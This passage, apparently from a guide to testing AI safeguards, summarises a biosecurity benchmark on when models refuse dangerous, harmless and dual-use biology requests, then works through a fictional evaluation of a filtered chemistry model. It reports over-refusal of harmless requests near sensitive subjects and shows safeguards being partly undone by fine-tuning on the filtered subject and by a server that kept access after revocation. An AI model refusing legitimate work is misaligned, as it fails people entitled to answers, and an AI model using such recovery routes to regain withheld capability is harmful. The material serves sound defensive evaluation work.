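The opposite error is to block people who should have access. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 expert-written biology requests that test for both errors. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone and always answer another 144, which are harmless. The remaining 149 concern dual-use research, and a model should answer them only for verified researchers. These are especially useful for testing a locked tool, because the tester can send the same request from an approved and an unapproved account and check that only the approved one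 gets an answer.

Among 52 models, the share of dangerous requests refused ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless requests, and the lowest answered 75%. Most of the harmless requests that models refused were close to dangerous subjects. A tester who samples mainly questions far from those subjects will therefore miss most of the wrong refusals that affect specialists, who work close to them every day.

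These results also go out of date. Within three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse almost 30% more of the requests it should refuse, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer. The owner of a tool should repeat the service checks after every announced update, and periodically in case there are unannounced ones.

### A worked report

The company, system and numbers in this example are fictional and serve only as illustration.

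Fennick, which runs a chemistry assistant called Dunlin, has filtered one class of compounds out of Dunlin's training data and moved the relevant records into a locked synthesis planner. It wants to host Dunlin and perhaps release the weights later. The tester gives each model ten attempts at each of 200 planning tasks on harmless compounds that Fennick filtered in the same way, and chemists check the routes. The score is the share of tasks with at least one workable route. All the models have their refusals switched off.

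Before testing, Fennick and the tester agree on these limits for the cleared model:

- a score of at most 20% after withdrawal
- at least 90% of the original model's score when both have the tool
- a recovery fraction of at most 25% after ordinary fine-tuning and 50% after training on the filtered subject
- every route closed within five minutes of revocation
- at most 5% of legitimate requests refused

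| Condition | Original model | Cleared model |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 61% | 14% |
| Approved planner | 78% | 72% |
| After withdrawal, in a new conversation | 61% | 15% |
| Published papers, no planner | 74% | 49% |
| No tool, after ordinary fine-tuning | 62% | 18% |
| No tool, after training on the filtered subject | 66% | 43% |
| Published papers, after training on the filtered subject | 76% | 64% |

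Tool dependence is 57 points (72 − 15) for the cleared model and 17 points for the original. With the planner, the cleared model reaches 92% of the original's score, so the filtering has done little harm to approved users. After the planner is withdrawn, the cleared model's score is within the limit and about the same as before it had the planner.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery fraction is (18 − 14) / (61 − 14) ≈ 9%, which passes. After training on the filtered subject, it is (43 − 14) / (61 − 14) ≈ 62%, which fails. The tester spent $20,000 on that training, and an adversary who spent more might recover more.

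When given published papers, the cleared model gets two-thirds of the way to the planner's score. Chemists with the same papers but no model scored 41%, so the model added only eight points.

Seven of the eight routes closed within two minutes of revocation. The eighth, a cloud partner's server, kept accepting requests for 47 minutes because it checked permissions only once an hour. The service wrongly refused 6 of 300 requests from ordinary chemists (2%) and 14 of 200 from approved users (7%). The 7% rate is over the limit, but 200 requests are too few to be sure that the true rate is also over it.

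The tester rejects the open release because anyone with the weights could repeat the training and Fennick couldn't stop them. The hosted version can go ahead once the partner's server checks permission at every request and passes a second revocation test. Fennick has a month to review the cases where approved users were refused and to test a larger sample.
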